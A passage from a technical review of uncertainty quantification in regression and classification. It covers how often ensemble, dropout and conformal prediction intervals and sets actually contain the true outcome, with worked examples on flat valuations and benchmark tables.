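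The results mostly fit this explanation. If the intervals leave out noise, coverage should be lowest on data where noise makes up most of the error. This is probably true of Wine Quality, where all seven methods had almost the same typical error (between 0.64 and 0.68), which suggests that flexible models had little left to learn from the features. The ensemble's intervals covered 39% of the true values there and were a quarter as wide as those of linear regression. For normal errors, a 95% interval cut to a quarter of its width would cover about 37%.

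The ensemble's coverage was higher on Naval Propulsion (80%), whose outcomes come from a simulation and may contain little noise, and on Yacht Hydrodynamics (92%). Disagreement between networks can produce good coverage when it is large compared with the noise. By the same arithmetic as above, if the disagreement accurately reflects the size of the networks' actual errors, its standard deviation has to be about 1.5 times that of the noise for the interval to cover 90%.

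Other results indirectly support this to some extent. On Wine Quality, the SVI intervals were 2.7 standard deviations wide, about as wide as those of linear regression, which is hard to explain unless SVI's variance included the noise. Ensembles also did well in the study's classification tests, where each network outputs a probability for every class and can therefore express uncertainty from noise on its own.

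Missing noise isn't the only cause of low coverage. On Yacht Hydrodynamics, dropout's intervals were wider on average than the ensemble's (0.54 against 0.45 standard deviations) but covered 39% of outcomes instead of 92%. The noise was the same for both methods, so the most likely explanation is that dropout's predictions were further from the truth. The small number of networks also reduced the ensemble's coverage, but this loss was minor compared with dropout's. Even if the true outcome behaved like a 41st prediction, it would fall between the second-lowest and second-highest of the other 40 only 37 times in 41, or 90% of the time.

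So the 63% figure is a valid warning about treating the spread of several networks as a prediction interval, which people might really do. It is much weaker evidence that ensembles are overconfident about model uncertainty, which the spread is meant to measure. The spread might even be a good guide to that uncertainty, but we can't check this with real data because, as Sluijterman and colleagues point out, testing an interval for the true function requires knowing the function.

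NVIDIA's software documentation, *Uncertainty Quantification*, now warns users that the spread of ensemble or dropout predictions estimates only model uncertainty unless they add a separate noise output. It tells them to base prediction intervals on the total variance.

### Networks that also predict the noise

The ensemble in Kompa and colleagues' study also differs from the best-known version of the method. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017 with networks that have two outputs, a prediction μ and a variance σ². For each training case with outcome y, the network minimises

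(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second. For example, if the prediction is off by 2, the loss is 2.0 with a variance of 1, falls to 1.2 with a variance of 4 and rises again to 1.5 with a variance of 16. The best variance for a single case is the squared error, here 4. The network can't determine the error of each case in advance, so it learns the average squared error of cases with similar features. It can then give older flats wider intervals than modern ones.

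To combine the networks, the user adds the two kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = variance of the predictions μ + average of the predicted variances σ².

The 90% interval is then the average prediction ± 1.64 times the square root of this total, and the 95% interval uses 1.96 instead. Dropout can produce intervals the same way if its network has the two outputs.

Dewolf and colleagues tested both versions of dropout, with and without predicted noise, on ten data sets with 50 random splits of each. Each network had one hidden layer of 64 units, both versions made 50 predictions per case, and the intervals were meant to cover 90% of outcomes. Comparing the two versions is close to a controlled test of the missing-noise explanation, although they also minimise different losses during training. The table shows five of the data sets, including three from the shared benchmark. Widths are again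 in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Data set | Coverage without predicted noise (%) | Coverage with predicted noise (%) | Width without | Width with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Strength | 58 | 94 | 0.53 | 1.21 |
| Naval Propulsion | 96 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Power Plant | 35 | 94 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Crime | 55 | 93 | 0.66 | 1.68 |
| Tennessee pupils | 31 | 88 | 0.75 | 2.87 |
| **Average coverage, all ten** | 62 | 94 | | |

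On the Power Plant data, both versions explained 94.5% of the variation in the outcome, so their predictions were equally accurate. Coverage still rose from 35% to 94% because the second version's intervals were four times as wide. Deep ensembles of five networks with predicted variances also averaged 94% coverage over the ten data sets. Dewolf and colleagues removed the predicted noise from these methods too, and the methods could no longer reach the required coverage, much like ordinary dropout.

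Other researchers had measured the coverage of deep ensembles on the shared benchmark before Kompa and colleagues did. *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (2018) proposed training networks to output the two limits of an interval directly. To compare this with deep ensembles, which had the best published log-likelihoods at the time, *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* turned each ensemble's normal distribution into an interval by cutting off its tails. Another paper on direct interval networks, *PIVEN* (2020), gives the coverage of 95% intervals from deep ensembles on five data sets that Kompa and colleagues also used:

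| Data set | 40 ordinary networks, Kompa and colleagues (%) | Deep ensembles, *PIVEN* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 59 | 87 |
| Concrete Strength | 59 | 92 |
| Energy Efficiency | 87 | 99 |
| Kin8nm | 67 | 97 |
| Naval Propulsion | 80 | 98 |
| **Average** | 70 | 95 |

The two studies trained their networks differently, so the noise may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is large on every data set and always in the direction this explanation predicts.

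Instead of using a separate variance output, *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes*, a 2026 paper on approximate Bayesian methods, estimates a single noise variance for each data set. It subtracts the average model variance from the variance of the training errors, then adds the result to the model variance of every test case before counting coverage. This is easy to do with any method, but the added variance is the same for every case, so it can't widen the intervals more for cases that are harder to predict.

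### Where predicted noise falls short

Allowing for noise made coverage much better, but the intervals were often the wrong size. Average coverage was 94%, which is too high for intervals meant to cover 90%. On the Naval Propulsion dataset, the deep ensembles of Dewolf and colleagues covered 99.5% of outcomes with intervals 1.9 standard deviations wide, while plain dropout covered 96% with intervals 0.35 wide. The deep ensembles predicted less accurately there, so part of the extra width reflected their larger errors.

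Two of the data sets, on feedback to blog posts and the number of comments on online posts, are very skewed, because most posts get little response and a few get an enormous one. On these, deep ensembles and dropout with predicted noise covered 96% to 97% of outcomes, but their average intervals were about a hundred times as wide as those of other methods. Dewolf and colleagues judged these widths nonsensical and left them out of the comparison. The squared error in the training loss is probably a cause, because a few extreme outcomes can dominate it, and the widths fell sharply when the researchers removed the largest values. But Dewolf and colleagues also suggest that a huge interval may reflect the model's uncertainty better than a modest one, because the model was trained on almost no examples of extreme posts.

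On small data sets, the intervals can still be too narrow. The deep ensembles in *PIVEN* covered only 87% of cases on Boston Housing, eight percentage points below the stated level. With 506 cases, sampling error would explain a gap of only one or two points. A likely reason is that a network learns its variances from its errors on the training data. Because it has already fitted its predictions to those cases, these errors tend to be smaller than its errors on new ones. Errors on cases kept out of training don't have this bias.

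## How much does recalibration on held-out data repair?

Held-out errors can be used directly to set the width of an interval. If 90% of a model's valuations of held-out flats were within 1.1 million kroner of the price, a bank can put 1.1 million on either side of every later valuation. Split conformal prediction adds a small correction to this procedure, which makes it possible to prove the expected coverage for any model and any distribution of prices.

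### Split conformal prediction

The procedure is:

1. Split the labelled cases at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Train the model on the training set alone.
3. Compute the absolute error, |y − f̂(x)|, for every calibration case.
4. Sort these errors and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call it q.
5. For a new case, give the interval from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q.

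Take 19 calibration flats with these absolute errors, in millions of kroner:

0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.41, 0.47, 0.54, 0.62, 0.70, 0.81, 0.95, 1.10, 1.60.

For a 90% interval, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 1.10 million, so a flat valued at 4.3 million gets an interval from 3.2 to 5.4 million.

The new flat's error, though still unknown, brings the total from 19 errors to 20. If the 20 flats are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It is no larger than q, the 18th smallest of the original 19 errors, exactly when it ranks among the 18 smallest of all 20, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. With the 17th smallest error as q, the probability would be only 85%, even though 17 of 19 is 89.5%.

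Guo, Luo and Zhou (2026) use the same argument about ranks in *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* to prove the guarantee for their method. The argument assumes nothing about the model or the shape of the error distribution. If there are no ties, the interval covers the new outcome with probability ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

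A very small calibration set can't give a finite interval at a high nominal level. A 99% interval based on the 19 flats would need the 20th smallest error, but there are only 19. Dheur and Ben Taieb add infinity to the list of errors, so the interval becomes the whole number line. A finite interval requires at least 9 calibration cases at the 90% level, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

The theorem puts no limit on width, so a poor model also gets 90% coverage, only with wider intervals.

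The calibration cases must stay out of training, since otherwise their errors are not exchangeable with the error on a new case. When Dewolf and colleagues deliberately calibrated several models on the data used to train them, coverage fell sharply for some of the models.

### Conformalized quantile regression

The basic method gives every flat an interval of the same width. One way to vary the width is to divide each calibration error by an estimate of how hard that case is to predict, then multiply q by the corresponding estimate for the new case. Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed in 2019, starts instead from a model that predicts the two limits of the interval.

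For a 90% interval, the model learns to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles of the price from the flat's features. Ordinary training penalises squared errors, but quantile regression uses a penalty that depends on the direction of the error. For the 95% quantile, each krone by which the price exceeds the prediction adds 0.95 to the penalty, and each krone by which it falls short adds 0.05. The average penalty is lowest when 5% of prices lie above the prediction. Adding the penalties for both limits and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score from earlier, so training minimises that score directly.

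Nothing guarantees that the learned limits have the right coverage on new data, so the calibration step measures how far they are off. If the model gives limits l and u, the score of a calibration case is

max(l − y, y − u).

This score is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range, and is negative if the outcome is inside. For example, an older flat with a range of 3.4 to 5.2 million that sells for 5.3 million has a score of 0.1. A modern flat with a range of 4.1 to 4.5 million that sells for 4.2 million has a score of −0.1. The ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score is again q, and the final interval runs from l − q to u + q. The argument about ranks still applies, because it works for any score that the training set alone defines.

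Calibration widens every interval when q is positive and narrows every interval when q is negative. In Dewolf and colleagues' test on the Naval Propulsion dataset, quantile regression intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 99.7%. Calibration reduced coverage to 90.0% and the average width from 0.54 to 0.37 standard deviations of the outcome.

The correction is rather crude because it is the same for every case. If q is 0.15 million, the modern flat's interval grows from 0.4 to 0.7 million (75%) and the older flat's from 1.8 to 2.1 million (17%). If the original intervals were too narrow only for older flats, the modern flat's interval would still widen by the larger proportion. Both limits also move by the same amount, even if the model was wrong about only one of them. Guo and colleagues point out that the intervals can be unbalanced when the outcome is skewed.

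### One calibration set

The 90% in the theorem is an average over both new cases and calibration sets, but a bank has only one calibration set. If its 19 flats happen to be easy to value, q will be too small and every later interval will be too narrow.

We can work out how much this matters. Replace each calibration error by its percentile among all the errors the trained model would make on new cases. If errors are continuous and cases independent, these percentiles are random draws from an even spread between 0 and 1. The true coverage of the intervals is the percentile of q, which is the k-th smallest of n such draws, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. This has a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1) and its standard deviation is roughly √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). For 90% intervals:

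| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of true coverage (percentage points) | Share of calibration sets that give true coverage below 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 | 27% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.2% |

About 45% of calibration sets with 100 cases give true coverage below 90%. The theorem still holds because coverage averaged over all calibration sets is at least 90%, but a user can't count on any one set reaching that level. A user who needs more certainty can collect more calibration cases or calibrate at a slightly higher level, such as 93%.

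Benchmarks usually draw a new calibration set for every split and report the average coverage, which hides how much coverage varies with the calibration set. The spread between splits reflects both this variation and the sampling error of the test set. In the experiments of Dewolf and colleagues, the Concrete Strength data set had about 412 calibration cases and 206 test cases per split. Together, the two sources of error should give a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and the observed values for eight calibrated methods ranged from 2.2 to 2.8. For a data set on traffic in São Paulo, with only 54 calibration and 27 test cases, the expected standard deviation is 6.7 points and the observed values ranged from 5.6 to 8.2.

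### Ten data sets before and after calibration

Dewolf and colleagues compared four classes of methods: Bayesian methods, ensembles, methods that predict the limits directly, and conformal prediction. They also applied conformal calibration to every method in the first three classes. They trained the uncalibrated versions on the full training set, but held out half of it to calibrate the calibrated versions. The table gives the coverage of intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes. Coverage is averaged over 50 splits of each data set, and each range runs from the data set with the lowest average to the one with the highest.

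| Method | Class | Average before calibration (%) | Range before (%) | Range after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process (eight data sets) | Bayesian | 88 | 78.2–92.8 | 85.9–90.2 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | Bayesian | 93 | 89.1–97.9 | 89.2–90.4 |
| Dropout | Ensemble | 62 | 30.9–96.2 | 89.7–91.3 |
| Dropout with predicted noise | Ensemble | 94 | 86.5–100.0 | 90.0–90.9 |
| Deep ensemble | Ensemble | 94 | 88.4–99.5 | 89.3–90.9 |
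| Quantile regression | Direct | 90 | 80.7–99.7 | 89.9–90.4 |
| Ordinary network | Conformal | – | – | 89.9–90.6 |
| Random forest | Conformal | – | – | 89.0–91.0 |

Quantile regression shows most clearly what calibration adds. Without calibration, its coverage already averaged 90%, but only because low coverage on the traffic data (81%) and the Tennessee pupils (84%) offset nearly 100% on Naval Propulsion. Calibration did not change the average, but it removed almost all of the variation between datasets.

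The exact Gaussian process is the exception, with only 85.9% coverage on Naval Propulsion after calibration. Chance can't explain a four-point shortfall over 50 splits with thousands of calibration and test cases, so some condition of the theorem must have failed in those runs. Numerical error is one possible cause, because the model's prediction errors on this data set were close to zero.

Recalibration corrected dropout's coverage but did not make its uncertainty estimates much more useful. On the Power Plant dataset, coverage rose from 35% to 90% as the average interval width grew from 0.20 to 0.76 standard deviations. An ordinary network that used the same interval width for every case also reached 90% coverage, with a width of 0.75, so the spread of the dropout predictions had not helped narrow the intervals.

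On the two very skewed data sets about online posts, calibrated deep ensembles covered 90% of outcomes, but the average widths of their intervals were still too extreme to report. Applying the same correction to every case can't repair a model whose interval limits are wildly wrong for some cases.

Calibration also leaves less data for training. On simulated data from a robot arm (puma32H), the deep ensemble explained 93% of the variation in the outcome when trained on the full set but only 70% when trained on half of it. Its average interval grew from 1.03 to 1.62 standard deviations, even though its coverage fell from 95% to 90%. For the Gaussian process on Concrete Strength, coverage rose by only 1.3 percentage points while the intervals became 23% wider. This explains why, in tests by Dewolf and colleagues, methods with roughly correct coverage often gave narrower intervals without calibration.

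An even split probably gives calibration more data than it needs. When the researchers used three quarters of the data for training and one quarter for calibration, the intervals became 7% narrower on average, with no significant change in coverage. Random forests can save data in another way. Each tree trains on a random part of the training set, so every case is left out of some trees, and those trees' errors on that case can be used for calibration. This allows the whole data set to be used for both training and calibration, although the simplest version of the method has no formal guarantee.

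### Recalibration against training penalties

Dheur and Ben Taieb used their 57 data sets to test whether networks are calibrated at every level, and whether correcting them works better after training or during it. They trained three kinds of network. Two predicted a mixture of three normal distributions, which can represent outcomes that are skewed or have several peaks. They trained one of these on the log-likelihood and the other on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect averages the quantile penalty over all levels. The third kind predicted 64 quantiles. They split each data set at random five times, using 65% of the cases for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing.

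Before recalibration, the networks were miscalibrated on many of the data sets, but the paper gives inconsistent counts. For the log-likelihood network, it states both that most data sets have a p-value of zero and that the test rejects calibration for 11 of the 57. A p-value of zero here means that the observed calibration error was larger than all 10,000 errors simulated for a perfectly calibrated model. Such a p-value is below 1 in 10,000, which is under even the strictest threshold after correcting for 57 tests (0.01/57, or 0.000175). The test therefore rejects calibration for every data set with a p-value of zero, which is at least 29 data sets. The paper's appendix supports the higher count, noting that the observed error exceeded all the simulated ones "in a lot of cases". Most likely, 11 is the number of data sets on which the test did not reject calibration, leaving 46 rejections.

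Correction after training took two forms. For the quantile network, it was conformalized quantile regression. For the other two, it was quantile recalibration, which relabels the network's percentiles. For example, if only 88% of calibration outcomes fall below the network's 95th percentile but 95% fall below its 99th, the old 99th percentile becomes the new 95th. Correction during training adds a penalty to the loss:

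loss = ordinary loss + λ × measure of miscalibration on the training data.

Dheur and Ben Taieb tried six values of λ. They chose the one with the lowest calibration error on the validation data, provided it didn't raise the CRPS by more than 10%.

Recalibrating after training gave significantly better calibration than the penalties for all three networks. Adding a penalty to a network that was also recalibrated after training did not significantly improve calibration, and it made the other scores worse. Recalibrating on the training data violates the conditions for the guarantee, but it still tended to beat the penalties. Using a separate calibration set worked better still.

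With the log-likelihood network, the penalties improved calibration without harming the other scores, while recalibration after training raised the CRPS somewhat. The comparison is a little uneven because the limit on the CRPS applied only to the penalties. With the quantile network, conformalized quantile regression beat the penalties on both calibration and CRPS.

### Why quantile recalibration is a conformal method

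Quantile recalibration began as a separate technique, but Dheur and Ben Taieb proved that one version of it is a form of conformal prediction. The proof uses the PIT value, the percentile of the model's forecast where the outcome fell.

Conformal prediction can use the PIT value as its score. To set an upper limit that 90% of outcomes should fall below, it takes the ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9⌉-th smallest PIT value in a calibration set of n cases. If that value is 0.96, the limit for a new case is the 96th percentile the network predicts for it. Quantile recalibration uses the percentile that 90% of the calibration outcomes fell below, which is the same percentile if the method computes that share by dividing by n + 1 instead of n. The two methods then agree at every level, so the conformal guarantee also applies to the recalibrated percentiles.

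The usual version of recalibration divides by n. With 100 calibration cases, it picks the 90th smallest PIT value, and the PIT value of a new outcome falls below that with probability 90/101, or 89.1%, very close to the 90% target. The conformal version picks the 91st smallest, which raises the probability to 90.1%. The link to conformal prediction probably explains why recalibration did so well against the penalties, which have no guarantee on new data.

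*Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2024), a follow-up on the same 57 data sets, built recalibration into training. Its network recalibrates its predictions on every training batch and is trained on the log-likelihood of the recalibrated predictions. The network still needs a final recalibration on separate data, because it was fitted to the training batches. After that step, its log-likelihood was better on most data sets than that of an ordinary network, even though the ordinary network also trained on the cases held out for calibration.

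The standard conformal method for central intervals widens the range of percentiles equally on both sides, which makes it wider than necessary if the network errs in one direction. In *Conformalized Percentile Interval*, Zou, Zhu and Nan (2026) use PIT values to choose the lower and upper percentiles separately. They simulated a model whose predictions were consistently too low, with 200 calibration cases and 5,000 repetitions. Both methods covered slightly less than 90% of outcomes, but choosing the percentiles separately narrowed the range by 34% to 36%.

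### Recent comparisons

In recent comparisons on tabular data, nearly every conformal method reaches its nominal coverage. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) tested seven methods on 13 data sets, with 50 runs of each, and all had coverage close to 90%. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) found the same for methods that predict several outcomes at once, also on 13 data sets.

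Random splits make the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so the theorem already implies coverage near 90%. Observing that coverage confirms that the researchers implemented the method correctly, but it is little evidence about the model or about later data from a changed market. Differences in interval width are more informative than coverage here.

*PCS-UQ* (2025) compares its own method with three conformal methods on 17 data sets. The method selects models that predict well and refits them on resampled data before calibrating. All four methods reached 90% coverage, but the PCS-UQ intervals were narrower on 15 data sets and about as wide on the other two. The comparison favored the conformal methods, because the researchers chose for each one the underlying model that gave the narrowest intervals on the test data.

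*SPACR* (Messoudi, Rousseau and Destercke, 2026) compared five conformal methods on 12 tabular and two image data sets, at levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. The method it proposes, also called SPACR, trains a network to minimize a sum of prediction error, interval width and a penalty for outcomes outside the interval, then calibrates it in the usual way. Four of the five methods had coverage within about 1.5 percentage points of the nominal level in every test.

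The fifth method, DOICR, simulates the calibration step during training. On Brazilian Houses, it averaged 72% coverage against a target of 90%, with a standard deviation of 40 points over five runs. Four runs at 90% and one at zero would give these figures. On the image data set Drift, the average of 54% and standard deviation of 49 points would fit three runs at about 90% and two at zero. Training probably failed completely in the runs at zero, since calibration would have corrected intervals that were merely too narrow.

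Which method gives narrower intervals can depend on the nominal level, so a comparison at 90% may not hold at 99%. On CPU Act, a data set about computer activity, SPACR's median interval at the 90% level was 0.24 wide, against 0.15 for a conformal method that scales its intervals by estimated difficulty. At 99%, SPACR's median interval was 0.37 wide and the other method's was 0.66.

When two methods have equal coverage, the one with narrower intervals on average is not necessarily better. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that coverage and average length are not enough to judge a method. In the earlier example of modern and older flats, for instance, the method with narrower intervals on average had the worse interval score.

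### Tabular foundation models

The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known. These are large networks trained on many other data sets. Given a table of labelled cases, they predict new ones without further training. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), they now outperform gradient-boosted trees, the previous leaders, on small and medium-sized benchmarks.

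TabPFN gives a full distribution for each outcome. *FIRE* (2026) describes how the model divides the possible outcomes into narrow buckets and gives each a probability, which the software adds up to find any quantile. A 95% interval needs no calibration set, so TabPFN can use all the labelled cases for prediction.

The first coverage results for TabPFN are good but uneven. *TabPFN* (2025), an evaluation of the model, measured 95% intervals on five real data sets, including Kin8nm from the shared benchmark. Coverage averaged 95.2%, with some variation between data sets. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found lower coverage on nine test problems. It used the regions where TabPFN's predicted density was highest, evidently at a 95% level, and these contained between 88.2% and 94.5% of outcomes. Part of the shortfall may come from choosing regions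 this way, because it favours places where the model overestimates the density.

Four conformal methods brought coverage in the same nine problems to between 94.6% and 95.6%, but their regions differed greatly in length. In one problem, TabPFN's own regions covered 89% of outcomes with an average length of 0.9. The conformal versions all covered between 95% and 96%, with average lengths from 1.9 to 22.1.

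*TabReliBench* (2026) compared seven tabular foundation models with BART, an older Bayesian method that adds up many small decision trees. The foundation models' intervals were already close to nominal coverage, so conformal calibration helped BART more. After calibration equalised average coverage, all seven foundation models still had narrower intervals than BART. No calibration method consistently removed undercoverage in the worst-covered subgroups.

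## Do prediction sets in classification contain the true class as often as stated?

On average, prediction sets usually contain the true class as often as stated, and uncalibrated sets often contain it more often. A classifier can reach high coverage just by being accurate, so high coverage doesn't by itself show that its uncertainty estimates are good. Coverage for a single class can be far below the average.

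### Sets from the classifier's own probabilities

Kompa and colleagues used the simple 95% sets described earlier, adding classes from most to least probable until their total probability reached at least 95%. If a classifier gives four classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the first two total 0.90 and the first three total 0.97, so the set contains the first three.

Sets built this way always contain the top class, so their coverage can't fall below the classifier's top-1 accuracy (the share of cases in which the top class is the true one). For example, if a classifier labels 97% of images correctly and always gives the top class a probability of 100%, each set contains one class and the sets cover 97% of the images. They meet a 95% coverage target even though the probabilities don't indicate which 3% of the labels are wrong. Regression intervals have no such minimum coverage,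 because even an accurate point prediction almost never equals the outcome exactly.

The last class added also tends to take the total past 95%. If the four probabilities above are correct, the set contains the true class 97% of the time. With only two classes, at 0.94 and 0.06, the set has to include both, so it always contains the true class. Even perfect probabilities therefore lead to overcoverage, and coverage of exactly 95% would suggest a slightly overconfident classifier.

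This makes it hard to learn much from the unshifted results of Kompa and colleagues. They tested seven methods, including ensembles, dropout, variational inference and an ordinary network, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). All seven had very high coverage, which the researchers link to top-1 accuracy. The prediction sets would rarely miss the true class on familiar images, but this doesn't show that the methods were more uncertain when they were likely to be wrong, or that ensembles and dropout avoid the problems they had in regression.

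Coverage among the images that the classifier gets wrong is more informative than overall coverage. If accuracy is 93% and overall coverage is 95%, the classifier gets seven of every 100 images wrong, and the sets contain the true class for only two of those seven. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kompa and colleagues measured coverage only on corrupted images.

We can remove the overshoot by sometimes leaving out the last class. In the four-class example, dropping the third class with probability 0.02/0.07, or 29%, brings the expected total down to exactly 0.95. This also removes the floor, since a top class with a probability of 0.99 is now left out 4% of the time, leaving an empty set. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) tested such randomised sets on ImageNet with nine standard networks.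 The networks' probabilities were first made more realistic by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. The 90% sets then contained the true class for between 88.5% and 89.6% of images. The shortfall was small, but the sets were often very large, averaging 75 classes for one network.

### APS and RAPS

Conformal prediction corrects the coverage with the same ranking argument as in regression. It needs only a score for how badly a class fits an image. A common score, usually called LAC (for "least ambiguous classifier"), is one minus the model's probability for the class. If the calibration images give a cutoff of 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. In the four-class example, those are the first two classes.

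*Adaptive prediction sets* (APS), from *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020), use the running total as the score instead. For example, if sets holding 93% of the estimated probability contain the true class for 90% of the calibration images, APS uses a cutoff of 93% for new images. This is meant to give hard images larger sets and easy images smaller ones.

With 1,000 classes, APS sets can become very long. Suppose that the top five classes hold 90% of the probability and the other 995 share the remaining 10% equally. Reaching a cutoff of 93% then takes about 300 more classes, and the order in which they enter is close to random. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed, add a penalty for low-ranked classes:

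score = running total + λ × (number of places below rank k).

With k = 5 and λ = 0.01, the sixth class scores 0.91, the seventh 0.92 and the eighth just over 0.93. At the same cutoff, the set would contain seven classes instead of about 300. In practice, RAPS calibrates its own cutoff using the penalised scores, so the conformal guarantee still holds.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used 20,000 ImageNet images for calibration and 20,000 for testing, in 100 random splits. APS and RAPS both covered 90% of images with every network, as expected from the theorem, but their set sizes were very different. The table shows results for four of the nine networks, along with a simple alternative that lists nearly the same number of top classes for every image.

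| Network | Accuracy (%) | Average size, uncalibrated | Average size, APS | Average size, RAPS | Average size, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Inception | 69.5 | 75.4 | 89.1 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

APS did much worse here than listing the top few classes. ResNeXt-101 was the most accurate of the nine networks, but its APS sets were larger than those of ResNet-18, because APS depends heavily on the many tiny probabilities of the least likely classes. RAPS sets were also smaller than the fixed list, though by less than one class for three of the four networks and by 1.3 classes for ResNet-18.

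A strong penalty keeps sets small but lowers coverage on hard images. With ResNet-152 and λ = 1, RAPS sets never had more than five classes. Sets of four or five classes contained the true class for only 83% of their images, compared with 93% for sets of at most one class. Without the penalty, coverage was 97% for sets of more than 100 classes and 88% for the smallest sets. A light penalty (λ = 0.001) kept coverage between 88% and 93% at every set size.

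Average size can also be misleading when a method involves chance. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* describes a trick that returns an empty set for a few per cent of inputs, chosen at random, and builds the other sets at a higher confidence level. Coverage stays the same and the average size can fall, but the method is no better. The paper suggests checking how much the set for the same input changes between runs. Randomised APS and RAPS sets also change a little between runs, though for a legitimate reason.

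### Coverage by class

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, imagine a system that reads head scans and produces a prediction set, a list of possible diagnoses that includes the true one 90% of the time. A doctor would not want to use it if the sets contained only common, fairly harmless conditions and never a brain haemorrhage. The relevant measure is coverage by class, the probability that the set contains the true class when that class is, say, haemorrhage.

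In one ImageNet example, standard conformal sets contained the true class for 89.8% of images overall, but for 99.2% of flamingos and only 50.8% of water jugs. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so rarity doesn't explain the low coverage for water jugs. The method applies one cutoff to all classes, so the sets more often omit a class that the network tends to confuse with others.

Prediction sets tend to miss the true class more often when it is rare, because a network that has seen few examples of a class tends to give it low probabilities. These misses barely affect average coverage because the class is rare.

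The direct remedy is to calibrate each class separately, using only calibration images of that class. This classwise method guarantees at least 90% coverage for every class, but each class now needs at least nine calibration images, and a class with fewer appears in every prediction set. The cutoff is still unreliable with ten images, leaving a 10.7% chance that the class's true coverage is below 80%.

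Ding and colleagues proposed a compromise called clustered conformal prediction. It uses part of the calibration data to group classes with similar score distributions, then uses the rest to set one cutoff for each cluster. Classes with too little data to place in a cluster get the standard cutoff. The method would guarantee coverage for each class if the classes in a cluster had identical score distributions, but in practice it guarantees coverage only for the cluster as a whole.

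The table shows their ImageNet results with the LAC score and a nominal level of 90%. The gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points.

| Calibration images per class | Standard: gap | Standard: size | Classwise: gap | Classwise: size | Clustered: gap | Clustered: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 354.4 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 23.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
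| 50 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

More calibration data did not improve the standard method, which already had thousands of images for setting its single cutoff. Clustering nearly halved the coverage gap while adding less than one class per set. Standard APS had an even smaller gap, 2.6 points, but included about 26 classes per set. On iNaturalist, where some families of species are much rarer than others, classwise sets still averaged 149 classes, compared with 3.7 for clustered sets, with 50 calibration images per class.

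Ding and colleagues recommend the standard method when most classes have fewer than ten calibration images, the clustered method when most have around 20 to 75, and the classwise method once even the rarest class has about 100. These boundaries come from four image data sets and may differ elsewhere.

Chance also contributes to these gaps. With 50 test images per class, a method with exactly 90% coverage for every class would show an average gap of about 3.3 points. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* warns that the measure needs many cases in each group.

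### Very rare classes

Clustering helps little when hundreds of classes have almost no data. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) tested prediction sets on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs covering 1,081 species, many of them very rare. Standard 90% sets averaged 1.6 species, but for 421 species they contained the right answer at most half the time. Classwise sets left no species that badly covered, but they listed 780 species on average, too many to help someone identify a plant.

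One of the paper's two compromises divides the probability of each species by its share of the training photographs before calibrating. Suppose a species that makes up 0.01% of the photographs gets a probability of 0.02, and one that makes up 5% gets 0.50. The ratios are 200 and 10, so the rare species enters the set first. The method raised the average set size to only 2.6 and cut the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180.

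The other compromise averages the standard and classwise cutoffs. With 99% of the weight on the classwise cutoff, sets shrank from 780 species to 7.6. This method guarantees only 80% overall coverage at a nominal level of 90%, although observed coverage stayed close to 90%.

The counts for individual species are rough because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test photographs. However, the summary measures were similar on a reduced data set with 100 test photographs per species.

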